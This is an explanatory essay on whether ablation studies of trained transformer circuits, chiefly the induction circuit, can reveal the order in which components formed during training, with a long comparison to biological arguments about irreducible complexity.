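# Does causal dependence between circuit components reveal the order in which they formed during training?

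## The question and the circuit it is usually asked about

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out which computations a trained neural network performs and which components perform them. One of their main tools is ablation, or knockout, in which they remove a component or overwrite its output and measure the effect on the network. If removing component X eliminates component Y's contribution, then Y depends on X. The question is whether this dependence also shows that X must have formed before Y or, where each is useless without the other, that the two must have formed at the same time.

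An ablation of this kind examines only the final weights, though training passed through thousands of earlier sets. In *How a model got its weights*, Sean Trott calls this a limitation of much research on language models, including his own, because studying the finished model shows what it does but little or nothing about how it got there. Naomi Saphra, who studies the training of language models, called the habit of studying only the finished model "interpretability creationism" in a 2023 essay of the same name in The Gradient.

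### Training, and the parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that did come next. The loss is zero if that probability was one, about 0.69 if it was one half, and higher if it was lower still. Training starts from random weights and repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, gradient descent computes, for each weight, how the average loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly, then shifts every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The shift depends only on the slope at the current weights, not on what a component might become useful for later. The slope for one weight also depends on the current values of the others,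 so the training signal that reaches a component changes as its neighbours change.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment of training. The spacing of checkpoints matters because if two components both appear between one checkpoint and the next, the checkpoints don't show which appeared first. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, saved 200 checkpoints of each small model, one every 50 steps, but only 14 or 15 of each large model, mostly at intervals that doubled.

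Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector at every token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a numerical code for the token, and each layer adds its output to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and later layers read from it what earlier layers wrote. The vector has hundreds of dimensions even in small models, so it can carry different messages in different subspaces.

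Attention heads are the components that move information from one position to another. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. It scores how well each key matches the query, then converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, called the attention pattern. The head mixes the values in these proportions, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. Queries and keys therefore determine where the information comes from, and values determine what information is moved.

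A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one identifiable computation. If component B uses the output of component A, then A is upstream of B, and B is downstream of A.

### The induction circuit, step by step

Most discussion of circuit formation concerns the induction circuit, which has two parts. When token A was followed by token B earlier in a text and A has just occurred again, the circuit raises the probability of B. It does this for any A and B, including random tokens, even when B is the wrong prediction. Olsson and colleagues tracked how a model's predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book changed during training. Once induction heads had appeared, the model got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had twice been followed by "Dursley".

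In the sequence A B C D A, the upstream part of the circuit, a previous-token head in the first layer, attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The downstream part, the induction head in the second layer, operates at the final A. Its query carries the current token, and its keys come from the subspace where the previous-token head wrote, so the key at each position holds the preceding token's identity.

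| Position | Token | Written there by the previous-token head | Match with the query "A"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful (no predecessor) | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 | D | C | no |
| 5 | A | D | no |

The head therefore attends to position 2. The value vector at that position carries information about the token itself, B, which the head's output matrix uses to raise the score of B as the next token.

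In symbols, let e₁, e₂ and so on be the embeddings of the tokens, let P be the matrix with which the previous-token head transforms what it copies, and let M be the matrix that combines the induction head's query and key. The score with which position n attends to position j then contains the term

eₙ · (M P eⱼ₋₁),

which is large when the token at n is the same as the token just before j. M belongs to one head and P to the other. Set P to zero and the term is gone, however good M is. Elhage and colleagues, who reverse-engineered such a circuit in a two-layer model made only of attention heads, called its induction heads "totally reliant" on a previous-token head.

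No single head of the standard kind could do the job. Olsson and colleagues explain that a head computes its score from the contents of two positions, and position 2 contains no information about the token at position 1 unless an earlier head has written it there. Earlier heads can supply the needed information in more than one way. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the same researchers saw signs of another mechanism that produces the same behaviour with a different upstream head. That head finds the previous copy of the current token and records its position, and the induction head attends to the position after that one.

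*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) divides the circuit more finely, into five computations. The previous-token head (1) attends to the preceding token and (2) copies it forward. The induction head (3) reads query, key and value from the right subspaces, (4) matches query to key, and (5) copies the value to the output.

### Two inferences and their hidden premises

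The sequence inference runs as follows.

1. In the trained network, ablating the previous-token head abolishes the induction head's contribution.
2. So the induction head needs the previous-token head.
3. Nothing can form before the thing it needs.
4. So the previous-token head formed first.

The co-emergence inference starts from nearly the same facts.

1. In the trained network, neither head completes the pattern without the other.
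2. So neither lowers the loss on its own.
3. Training builds only what lowers the loss.
4. So neither can have formed while the other was missing, and they formed together.

Versions of both arguments are easy to find. In an essay in The Gradient, Saphra suggests that some features of a model may rely on others that were present earlier in training, just as complex eyes could evolve only after light sensing. Singh and colleagues write that "presumably" neither head is useful alone for reducing the loss. This is the second step of the co-emergence inference, but they do not claim that the heads formed at the same moment. The two arguments contradict each other when applied to the induction circuit, since one implies that the previous-token head formed first and the other that the heads formed together. Both depend on four premises that ablating the finished network cannot test.

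(a) One assumption is that the dependence found at the end of training held throughout. Singh and colleagues found a reason not to take this for granted. They trained two-layer models on a small matching task, in which the model sees two labeled pictures and must then label a repeat of one of them. When they cut the direct route from the first-layer heads to the output in the finished model, leaving the induction circuit intact, accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%. The same cut harmed performance considerably at earlier checkpoints, so the first-layer heads contributed directly to lowering the loss earlier in training but no longer did by the end. Dependence measured at the end can therefore differ from dependence earlier in training. The measurement covers the whole layer, so it does not show that the previous-token heads in particular changed roles.

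(b) A part forms only when it already lowers the loss. Gradient descent does not require this. It changes a weight whenever a small adjustment would lower the loss at all, and it changes many weights at once, so structure can also arise as a by-product. Saphra lists side effects of training among the possible origins of what researchers find in a finished model.

(c) The part has no use outside this circuit. Evidence from one-layer models weakens both inferences. These models cannot form induction heads, yet Elhage and colleagues found a head in one of them that attends mainly to the present or the previous token, and by their measure 10 of 12 heads in a one-layer model were largely devoted to copying. So attention to the previous token, which is half of the upstream part, and copying to the output, which is the last step of the downstream part, can both occur without an induction circuit.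 Of the five computations, the match in the middle seems most likely to have no use elsewhere. One-layer models are only a guide, because a two-layer model might build its previous-token head for other reasons.

(d) The components that do the job in the final model are the ones that first did it. A model usually has several previous-token heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer model of 3 million parameters with two previous-token heads and two induction heads. Singh and colleagues counted three previous-token heads in their model, each enough to lift at least one induction head above chance. When several components can fill a role, the one that fills it at the last checkpoint may not be the one that filled it first.

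Taken strictly, (b) and (c) together imply that the circuit never forms, because neither head can form until it lowers the loss, and neither lowers the loss until the other has formed. Yet the circuit does form. Inferring the order also requires (c) to be true of the induction head and false of the previous-token head. If (c) were false of the induction head, that head could have formed early for some other purpose. If (c) were true of the previous-token head, that head would have had no reason to form first. An ablation showing that the induction head reads from the previous-token head doesn't establish either condition.

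### What "depends" and "formed" can mean

An ablation runs a network forward with one component removed and the weights fixed. It detects run-time dependence, meaning that one component's contribution in the current network disappears without the other. Learning-signal dependence arises during training, when one component receives a useful gradient only after another has partly formed.

The formula for the attention score shows why people conflate run-time dependence with learning-signal dependence. When P is zero, the term eₙ · (M P eⱼ₋₁) vanishes, and so does any gradient that would have reached M through it. But the score has other terms, in which M acts on the plain embeddings, and the induction head's output matrix receives a gradient wherever the head attends. A head could therefore learn something useful while P is zero and come to rely on P later, which would be run-time dependence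 without learning-signal dependence. Conversely, a component might provide the signal that starts another one forming and then fall out of use, so ablating it at the end of training would change nothing.

Repeating the ablation at every checkpoint helps with premise (a) but does not close this gap. Singh and colleagues point out that such a series gives causal evidence about each checkpoint but only correlational evidence about learning, because the quantity it tracks may not have influenced how the rest of the network developed.

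"Formed" is even less precise. It can mean that the weights already hold the computation, so that the component would give the right output if it received the right input. It can mean that the characteristic attention pattern is visible. Or it can mean that the rest of the network uses the component's output, so that removing the component raises the loss. For a previous-token head, the first two nearly coincide, because its pattern depends on position and not on another head's output. An induction head can meet the first criterion without the second. M may hold the matching rule before any component writes predecessors into the residual stream, and it then shows no induction pattern. Such a head would fail the test of Olsson and colleagues, who define induction heads as heads that, on repeated random tokens, attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise its probability.

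Suppose that during training the induction head's weights are ready at step 1,000 and the previous-token head's at step 2,000. The induction head, which is downstream, formed first if we judge by weights. The two heads formed together at step 2,000 if we judge by their attention patterns or by their use in completing the pattern. Whether training ever happens this way is an empirical question, but the run-time dependence in the finished network would look the same if the order were reversed.

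Logic alone does supply one constraint. A joint behaviour cannot appear before the last part it needs. If T stands for the training step at which something is first in place, then

T(joint behaviour) ≥ max( T(upstream part), T(downstream part) ).

Saphra says in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that one might expect a structure and the function it is responsible for to arise together, and that in one kind of language model a certain internal structure did develop just before the model improved sharply at some difficult points of grammar. This leaves open the order in which the structure's own parts formed. So does the inequality, because it depends only on when the later part formed. If pattern completion appears at step 6,000, both heads were in place by then, but the upstream head may have formed 4,000 steps before the downstream one or 4,000 steps after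 it.

Causal dependence does constrain when one part of the circuit can appear. In the two-layer circuit, the induction head's attention pattern depends on both heads, so it cannot appear before some component writes information about each token's predecessor into the residual stream. The inference from dependence to order is sound to that extent. It applies to the pattern, not to the weights that produce it, and it allows the pattern and the predecessor information to appear at the same time.

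## What knocking out a component shows about a finished network

Knocking out a component always means replacing its output, because later layers still read the residual stream it wrote to. The researcher must choose the replacement, and that choice affects what the experiment measures.

### Kinds of ablation

Write a(x) for the vector that an attention head adds to the residual stream on input x. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that appear late in the training of reasoning models, splits this vector into two parts:

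a(x) = μ + δ(x),

where μ is the head's average output over a reference set of texts and δ(x) is whatever varies with the input. The first four definitions below follow *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). The last is a method that Olsson and colleagues used on induction circuits.

| Kind of ablation | What replaces the head's output | What the resulting damage measures |
|---|---|---|
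| Zero | a vector of zeros | the loss of both μ and δ(x) |
| Mean | μ | the loss of δ(x) only |
| Resample | the head's output on another input, drawn at random | the loss of information about this input, plus any harm from the wrong information |
| Counterfactual | the head's output on a matched input | the loss of whatever distinguishes the two inputs |
| Pattern-preserving | zeros, while later heads keep the attention patterns they had in the intact network | everything the head contributes except its influence on where later heads attend |

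Zero and mean ablation can give different results when μ is large. A head that adds the same vector to every input carries no information about the input, but the later layers trained with that vector present, so removing it with zero ablation can disrupt them. For this reason, *Thinking Sparks!* treats a large effect of zero ablation only as evidence of necessity under complete removal.

Zero ablation can also hide the damage it does. In most transformers, an operation called LayerNorm rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it. If an ablation shrinks the stream, this rescaling magnifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect for a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The remaining contributions grew on all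 of those tokens under zero ablation, on 98.75% under mean ablation and on 90.66% under resample ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been contributing positively to it.

A matched input makes the experiment more specific. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In the matched prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". They replaced the outputs of everything outside a proposed circuit with the outputs from the matched prompt, then checked whether the model still answered "Mary". This tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behavior, while knocking out the circuit itself tests whether it is necessary.

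Pattern-preserving ablation takes two passes through the network. In the first, the researcher runs it normally and records where each second-layer head attends. In the second, the researcher removes the first-layer heads' outputs but makes the second-layer heads use the recorded attention patterns. Any remaining damage must come from something other than changes in those patterns. The reverse experiment keeps the second-layer value vectors from the normal pass and lets the patterns change.

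### A table of knockouts, and why it has no dates

Suppose a circuit has two parts, X and Y, and has to choose between two equally likely labels. Its loss is near 0 when it always picks the right label and 0.69 when it guesses. In the two ideal cases, the four possible knockouts give these losses:

| Parts left in place | Loss if X and Y are jointly necessary | Loss if X and Y are redundant |
|---|---|---|
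| X and Y | 0 | 0 |
| X alone | 0.69 | 0 |
| Y alone | 0.69 | 0 |
| neither | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Jointly necessary parts behave like a logical AND and redundant parts like a logical OR. A single number separates them:

I = L(X alone) + L(Y alone) − L(X and Y) − L(neither).

It is +0.69 for the jointly necessary parts, −0.69 for the redundant ones, and 0 if each part lowers the loss by a fixed amount regardless of the other. Without the last row, redundant parts would look the same as parts that do nothing, because removing either one alone does not change the loss.

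Every entry in the table has the form L(w, s), where w is the set of final weights and s lists the parts left in place. Only s changes from row to row. The training step is not an input, so two training runs that ended at the same weights would produce the same table even if X formed first in one run and Y formed first in the other.

A finished network without Y differs from the network before Y formed, because all its other weights, including those of X, have since adjusted to Y's presence. The rows therefore can't be read from bottom to top as a history of training, with neither part at the start, one in the middle and both at the end. The co-emergence inference requires that X was useless at some earlier time when Y was missing, but the loss of 0.69 in the row "X alone" doesn't show this.

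### Knockouts in a trained induction circuit

Singh and colleagues ran these experiments on a transformer small enough to test head by head. It has two layers, each with eight attention heads, and no other processing components. It performs the matching task described earlier, in which it labels a repeat of one of two labeled pictures. The pictures come from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and the standard version of the task uses 50 characters and five labels. The researchers randomly reassign the labels for each sequence, so the network can't solve the task by memorizing each character's label. Guessing at random among all five labels gives 20% accuracy, and guessing between the two in the sequence gives 50%.

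All eight second-layer heads behave to some degree like induction heads. Removing the strongest, Head 3, lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any one of the other seven barely changed it. On this evidence alone, each of those seven looks dispensable, and Head 3 nearly so.

The researchers then did the reverse and switched off every second-layer head except one. Head 3 alone reached about 98%, and the other seven heads together did about as well. Head 3 is therefore nearly sufficient but also nearly unnecessary, which matches the redundant column of the table. Removing all eight heads, the remaining entry in the table, would leave a one-layer network, which can at best guess between the two labels.

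Accuracy exaggerates the redundancy, though. Head 3 alone mislabels 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences, while the full network, at 99.99% accuracy, mislabels about 8. The loss also keeps falling as the researchers switch heads back on in order of strength. The heads add their outputs together, and once the right label has the highest score, raising that score further changes few answers. Whether a head counts as redundant therefore depends partly on the measure.

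The upstream half of the circuit is harder to take apart, because the first layer does two jobs in this network. Its three previous-token heads (numbers 1, 2 and 5) help the induction heads find the right position. Other first-layer heads contribute to the values that the induction heads copy once they get there. Singh and colleagues separated the two roles by preserving either the patterns or the values of the second layer:

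| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with second-layer patterns preserved | Accuracy with second-layer values preserved |
|---|---|---|
| the three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| the other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| all eight | 55% | 11% |

With the patterns preserved, removing the previous-token heads barely reduces accuracy, so these heads affect accuracy almost entirely by influencing where the induction heads attend. In the middle column, removing all eight heads does less harm than removing five. Singh and colleagues suggest that the previous-token heads sometimes interfere with the values, which would explain why accuracy rises when they are removed too. Removing a head can thus raise or lower accuracy depending on which other heads are present.

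They also traced which previous-token heads serve which induction heads, by leaving one head active in the second layer at a time. Single knockouts in the first layer pointed to Head 2 as the only important previous-token head. Keeping one previous-token head at a time gave a different picture:

- Head 1 can support induction head 3.
- Head 2 can support induction heads 1, 2 and 3.
- Head 5 can support induction heads 1 and 3.

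The best single path, from Head 2 to induction head 3, reached about 90%. Induction head 3 thus depends on having some previous-token head, but not on any particular one of the three. The downstream role in this network needs the upstream role, but in most pairs of heads the downstream head doesn't need the upstream one, so we can't infer from the dependence between roles which head came first.

The finished network also doesn't reveal that the first layer contributed directly to the output early in training. Singh and colleagues suspect that this contribution came from simple associations between tokens, regardless of the text between them. As the first layer's direct contribution shrank, the second layer's grew.

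### Why "not needed" is often the wrong verdict

In the redundant circuit above, both parts work all the time. A knockout can also look harmless because other components change their output in response to it. Researchers call this self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers can partly compensate for an ablated layer. They studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements, and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token, with everything else fixed. The total effect is the change in that score when they ablate the layer and let all later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since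 an ablation should also break whatever relies on the layer. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and some late layers that normally lower the preferred token's score lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Their toy model shows how a knockout can miss a component completely. The output is y = x + f(x, u), where u is the input and x normally equals u. The function f is 0 when x equals u, and u otherwise. In the intact network, x supplies the whole output. When a knockout sets x to 0, f supplies u instead, so y doesn't change and the total effect of x is zero. An earlier explanation for such backups was dropout, a training method that switches units off at random and so favors networks that still work without them. The network they studied was trained without dropout,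 so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Self-repair doesn't require a dedicated backup, either. Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text and defined self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that isn't lost when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. They found that repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes overshooting so that the model did better without the head. LayerNorm alone offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Self-repair also occurs when a later component partly cancels an earlier one. If the earlier component adds 1 and this causes the later one to subtract 0.7, removing the earlier one lowers the score by only 0.3, because the cancellation disappears too.

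Recent work suggests that this kind of cancellation is common. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven families of open models, each layer partly reverses the previous layer's output. When they scaled a layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition rose or fell almost in proportion. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer in some cases wrote in the same direction as the missing output, partly replacing it. They caution that removal puts a model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this partial replacement may have a separate cause. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes the related point that a deletion tests only one strength of intervention, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that always responds in proportion.

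For induction circuits, parallel copies are probably a bigger problem than repair. Rushing and Nanda report that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired, but they call this anecdotal. Redundancy also varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies how models answer questions about pictures that conflict with what the models learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed many answers, but for 85.5% of those answers no single head's removal was enough. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%.

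Researchers can address this by removing suspected backups along with the main components, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does for the task with John and Mary. But greater damage doesn't prove that a researcher has found the right backups. Removing the main heads and the backups known from earlier work left accuracy at 71%. A competing selection method lowered accuracy to 18% but reproduced the effect of the known knockout less well.

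Knockouts can also produce the opposite error, making a component look needed when it isn't, because any large enough removal will hurt a network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) guards against this by comparing each circuit with a random set of components of the same size and type. Most circuits passed this test. But when the components were whole heads and layers, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. A component can be necessary for a task without being specific to it, so a knockout can't establish premise (c), that the part has no use outside its circuit.

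Repeating knockouts at every checkpoint can show how a component's importance changes during training, but these problems remain. In one of the models that Patrawala and colleagues followed through training, the correction between layers was absent 5% of the way through and had appeared by 21%. The same knockout could therefore understate a component's importance by different amounts at different checkpoints. Early checkpoints pose a more basic problem, because if a model can't yet do a task, there is no performance for a knockout to reduce. Tigges and colleagues consider circuits from such checkpoints generally not meaningful.

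### Necessity relative to the rest of the network

What a knockout measures is a difference,

Δ(X) = L(R, r) − L(R, X),

where R is the rest of the network, r is whatever the researcher puts in place of X, and L is the loss on a chosen set of inputs. If Δ is large, R as it now stands needs X for those inputs, at least when r is the alternative. If Δ is near zero, R can manage without X. This doesn't mean that X does nothing, and *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) reaches the same conclusion mathematically for an idealized network that stores information redundantly.

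The effect of removing a component depends on the rest of the network, as Head 3 in the network of Singh and colleagues illustrates. Removing it lowers accuracy by about 1% when the other seven second-layer heads are in place. When those seven are removed, the network reaches 98% accuracy with Head 3 and performs at chance without it, though Head 3's weights are the same in both cases. The rest of the network changes at every training step, so a component that the finished network needs may once have been optional, or the reverse.

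## How evolution produces parts that cannot do without each other

Biologists have debated since the nineteenth century what the interdependence of an organism's parts shows about their origin. That debate includes versions of the co-emergence inference and the main objections to it. In some biological cases, researchers also know something about the parts' history as well as their final form.

### Muller's argument

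The American geneticist H. J. Muller explained in 1918 how an optional part becomes a necessary one, and returned to the subject in 1939. *The Mullerian Two-Step* (Theobald, 2006) quotes both passages. Muller started from the premise that a mutation survives because of its effect on an organism that many earlier mutations have already shaped.

1. A new part spreads because it helps, although the organism managed without it.
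2. Other parts go on changing. They now change in an organism that has the new part, so changes that work only in its presence can survive too.
3. Some of these changes come to rely on the new part. Removing it now disables them, and the organism may die.

Muller wrote that traits that were "originally merely an asset finally became necessary". By 1939 he was using the idea to explain why evolution seldom truly reverses. Theobald calls the result interlocking complexity, after Muller's vocabulary. Muller also wrongly expected most mutations to be lethal in such tightly connected organisms. Most mutations are neutral, as Swamidass points out in a note to a forum copy of Theobald's essay, *The Mullerian Two-Step, or Why Behe's "Irreducible Complexity" is silly*.

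Suppose, for example, that a score from 0 to 1 measures how well an organism performs some function. Part A starts out in version A₁ and later changes into version A₂, which works better alongside part B but not at all without it.

| Stage | Parts present | Score | Score after removing B at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A₁ | 0.6 | (B does not exist yet) |
| 2 | A₁ and B | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | A₂ and B | 0.9 | 0 |

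The score rises at every stage, so natural selection can favor each change. At stage 3, removing B reduces the score to zero, and so does removing A if B can't do the job alone. A knockout study of the finished organism would therefore find that both parts are necessary, although A once worked alone and B arrived later.

The third step of the sequence inference is that nothing can form before the thing it needs. This history breaks that step if A₁ and A₂ count as the same part, because A then needs B and is older than B. If they count as different parts, this history is consistent with the step, because only A₂ needs B, and A₂ is younger than B. The same question arises for attention heads, since a head keeps its place in the network while its weights change throughout training.

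### Behe's argument and the replies to it

The biochemist Michael Behe drew the opposite conclusion from parts' dependence on each other. In his 1996 book *Darwin's Black Box*, he called a system irreducibly complex if several well-matched parts contribute to its basic function and removing any one of them effectively stops it working. His examples included a mousetrap, which cannot catch mice without its spring, blood clotting, and the flagellum, the rotating tail many bacteria swim with. Behe accepted that species descend from common ancestors, but he argued that natural selection could not have produced these biological systems and that an intelligent agent had designed them. Scientists overwhelmingly reject this conclusion, and in 2005 a US federal judge ruled in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* that intelligent design is not science.

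Behe argues that an irreducibly complex system can't arise directly, that is, through small improvements to a function that keeps working by the same mechanism. His reason is that any precursor missing a part would not have worked, and selection can only choose among systems that already work.

In *Darwin v. Intelligent Design (Again)*, the evolutionary biologist H. Allen Orr agreed that irreducibly complex systems exist but rejected the inference that they were designed. He gave Muller's explanation, in which part A does a job badly, part B improves it, and A later changes so that it can't work without B. Orr's example was the lung. Air bladders that turned into lungs gave animals an advantage by opening up dry land, and lungs became essential once limbs and other features had adapted to life there. Orr considered two other replies weak. The first was that mutations produced all the parts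 at once, which he thought hopelessly unlikely. The second was that the parts evolved separately for other purposes and then came together wholesale, which he compared to half a car's transmission suddenly helping with the airbag.

Behe (2001), in *Reply to My Critics*, objected that this example doesn't address his question. An animal dies without lungs, but he had asked whether a clearly bounded system stops working when it loses one of its own parts. If a land animal loses a limb, its lungs keep working. The distinction also applies to neural networks, where a head could be essential for completing repeated patterns but make little difference to the average loss on ordinary text.

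Behe conceded that Orr had exposed an ambiguity in his definition. Some tasks need only one part, even if the present system uses several, and for those Behe could imagine Orr's sequence happening. Other tasks need several parts because of how the mechanism works, as a lever needs a fulcrum. A flagellum needs a paddle, a rotor and a motor. Gated transport inside a cell needs a tag on the cargo, something that recognizes the tag, and a gate that opens in response. Behe amended his definition to cover only systems that are "necessarily composed" of several parts. In such a system, no part A could do the job, even badly, before part B was added.

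This is the strongest form of his argument, and the induction circuit fits it well because no single standard attention head can complete the pattern. The circuit therefore could not have begun with Muller's first stage, in which A does the whole job alone. Muller's argument explains how parts become more dependent on each other once something works, but not how the first working version of this circuit arose.

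Behe's wording leaves room for indirect routes, in which the function or the mechanism changes. The parts might have had other uses first, or the mechanism might have replaced a cruder one that served the same purpose. Biologists disagree about how much the first possibility can explain. Orr thought it too rare to be a general solution. The cell biologist Kenneth Miller made it central to his reply, noting that three of the mousetrap's five pieces can serve as a tie clip. The flagellum also shares components with a needle-like structure that some bacteria use to inject toxins into other cells, which suggests that the two have a common history. For the induction circuit, the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues support Miller's view, since attention to the previous token and copying to the output both appear in those models without an induction circuit.

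### The premise that both arguments share

Behe's argument and the co-emergence inference have nearly the same structure.

| | Behe's argument | Co-emergence inference |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Remove any part and the system stops working | Ablate either head and the pattern completion stops |
| Premise about the past | The system before it had the part was like today's system without it | The network before the head formed was like today's network without it |
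| Premise about the process | Selection keeps only what works | Training builds only what lowers the loss |
| Conclusion | The parts could not arise one by one | The heads formed together |

Both arguments depend on the premise about the past. In the example above, they require A₁ alone to score zero, but the knockout measures the score of A₂ alone. A₁ alone scores 0.6, so the conclusion is false even though the observation is correct.

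Behe came close to saying this himself. In *Reply to My Critics* he acknowledged that his definition concerns removing a part from a working system, whereas natural selection has to bring the parts together in the first place. He hoped to repair this defect later, but at the Dover trial in 2005 he testified that he had not yet done so because he did not consider it serious enough. In 2000 he had also offered a different definition, under which an evolutionary pathway is irreducibly complex if it contains at least one step that selection did not favor. This definition avoids the faulty premise because it describes the pathway and not the product. But a biologist cannot use a knockout to check whether a system meets it, and would already have to know the history that the original argument claimed to infer.

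Blood clotting shows that a knockout can be very different from a precursor. Behe cites experiments in which clotting failed in mice after researchers deleted the gene for fibrinogen, prothrombin or tissue factor. These results support his claim that today's mice need each of these proteins. But jawless fish clot their blood with six proteins instead of the full system's ten. These fish are living species, not ancestors of mice, so they don't reveal the order in which the mouse's system evolved. They do show that a smaller clotting system can work, even though a mouse's system fails when it loses one component.

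Another of these experiments involved plasminogen, the precursor of the protein that dissolves clots, and fibrinogen, the precursor of the material that clots are made of. Mice without plasminogen suffer from clots that they can't clear, while mice without fibrinogen bleed. The biochemist Russell Doolittle thought that mice lacking both were practically normal, but Behe correctly points out that they are indistinguishable from mice that lack only fibrinogen. Losing plasminogen as well makes no difference because there are no clots to dissolve. The double knockout thus shows that clotting comes before clearing when the system operates, but not which of the two genes is older.

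The premise that parts are useless until all of them are in place is much older than Behe's argument. In the nineteenth century, Herbert Spencer argued that the large horns of the extinct Irish elk were useless unless many other parts of the body grew at the same time, and that chance variation could not have produced all that growth in the right proportions. He took this as evidence that organisms inherit characteristics their parents acquired during life, while Behe took the same premise as evidence of a designer.

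### Routes to mutual need

Evolution can make parts depend on each other in several ways, and these leave different orders of origin behind the same pattern of need.

Muller's route can begin with duplication. Cells sometimes copy a gene by accident, and the spare copy is free to change because the original still does its job. Orr gives the example of myoglobin, which carries oxygen in muscle, and hemoglobin, which carries it in blood. The two are related, and we now need both. Chris Ho-Stuart, in the Talk.Origins Archive's *Irreducible Complexity as an Evolutionary Prediction* (2006), adapts an account by Miller to show how duplication could lengthen the clotting pathway:

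- At the start there are two proteins. Damaged tissue activates a protease, an enzyme that cuts other proteins, and the protease activates a clot-maker.
- A duplication produces two copies of the protease gene. Nothing changes, because the copies are identical.
- The copies diverge slightly into protease A and protease B. Either is enough for clotting, so the system is now redundant.
- Protease A gains the ability to activate protease B. Tissue still activates both, but the extra activation speeds up clotting.
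- Protease B loses its sensitivity to tissue, which it no longer needs. Clotting now requires all three proteins.

This is a plausible scenario, not a reconstructed history. In it, B is downstream of A in the finished pathway and needs it. Yet both descend from a single gene and became separate in the same event, so neither came first. The dependence arose later, when B lost its own connection to the tissue.

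Biologists have evidence of a comparable history in the V-ATPase, a protein machine that pumps protons across membranes in cells. Finnigan and colleagues (2012) reconstructed ancestral versions of a ring of proteins in the fungal pump. After the gene for one of these proteins duplicated, the two copies lost different abilities of the original protein, so the ring came to need both. Neither copy had to gain a new function for this to happen.

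Losses of this kind can happen without selection. Constructive neutral evolution, a theory that Arlin Stoltzfus first set out explicitly in 1999, explains how. Suppose protein A works by itself but happens to bind to protein B, which does nothing for A at first. Later a mutation damages A's ability to work alone. The mutation would be harmful in an organism without B, but binding to B makes up for the damage, so the mutation has no effect and can spread by chance, leaving A dependent on B. In the scores used above, performance would stay at 0.6 throughout, but removing B would lower it to zero only after the mutation. Each step can in principle reverse, but random mutations are more likely to damage A further than to restore its independence, so the dependence tends to deepen. Muller had allowed for something similar in 1939, when he wrote that a new part could become established "with or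 without the aid of selection".

RNA editing is one proposed case. In kinetoplastids, a group of single-celled organisms, many mitochondrial genes would produce faulty proteins if their RNA copies were left unedited. The cell corrects these copies at thousands of places, and in some lineages it does this with a complex of more than 70 proteins. Most organisms don't need such a system because their genes already contain the right sequence. If the errors had come first, they would have killed the organism, so the editing machinery probably existed before the errors accumulated.

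That last inference, from need to order, is reasonable because biologists have independent grounds for thinking that the need also existed in the past, since the cell depended on working mitochondrial proteins before it had an editing system. Knocking out the present-day editor could not provide those grounds. The inference also shows only that the editor came before the errors it corrects, not that it came before the genes that contain them.

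A part can also become necessary because another part has disappeared. Theobald illustrates this with a bridge of three stones side by side. Someone lays a flat stone across the top, which makes little difference, and later takes out the middle stone. The bridge now needs all three remaining stones, because removing any of them leaves a gap. No part was added when this need arose, and the finished bridge shows no trace of the missing stone. In 1985 the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith made the same point about biochemistry, using the example of an arch held up by wooden scaffolding until its stones can support each other. Some microbes have likewise lost the genes for making certain nutrients that neighboring species release, so they can't grow without those neighbors.

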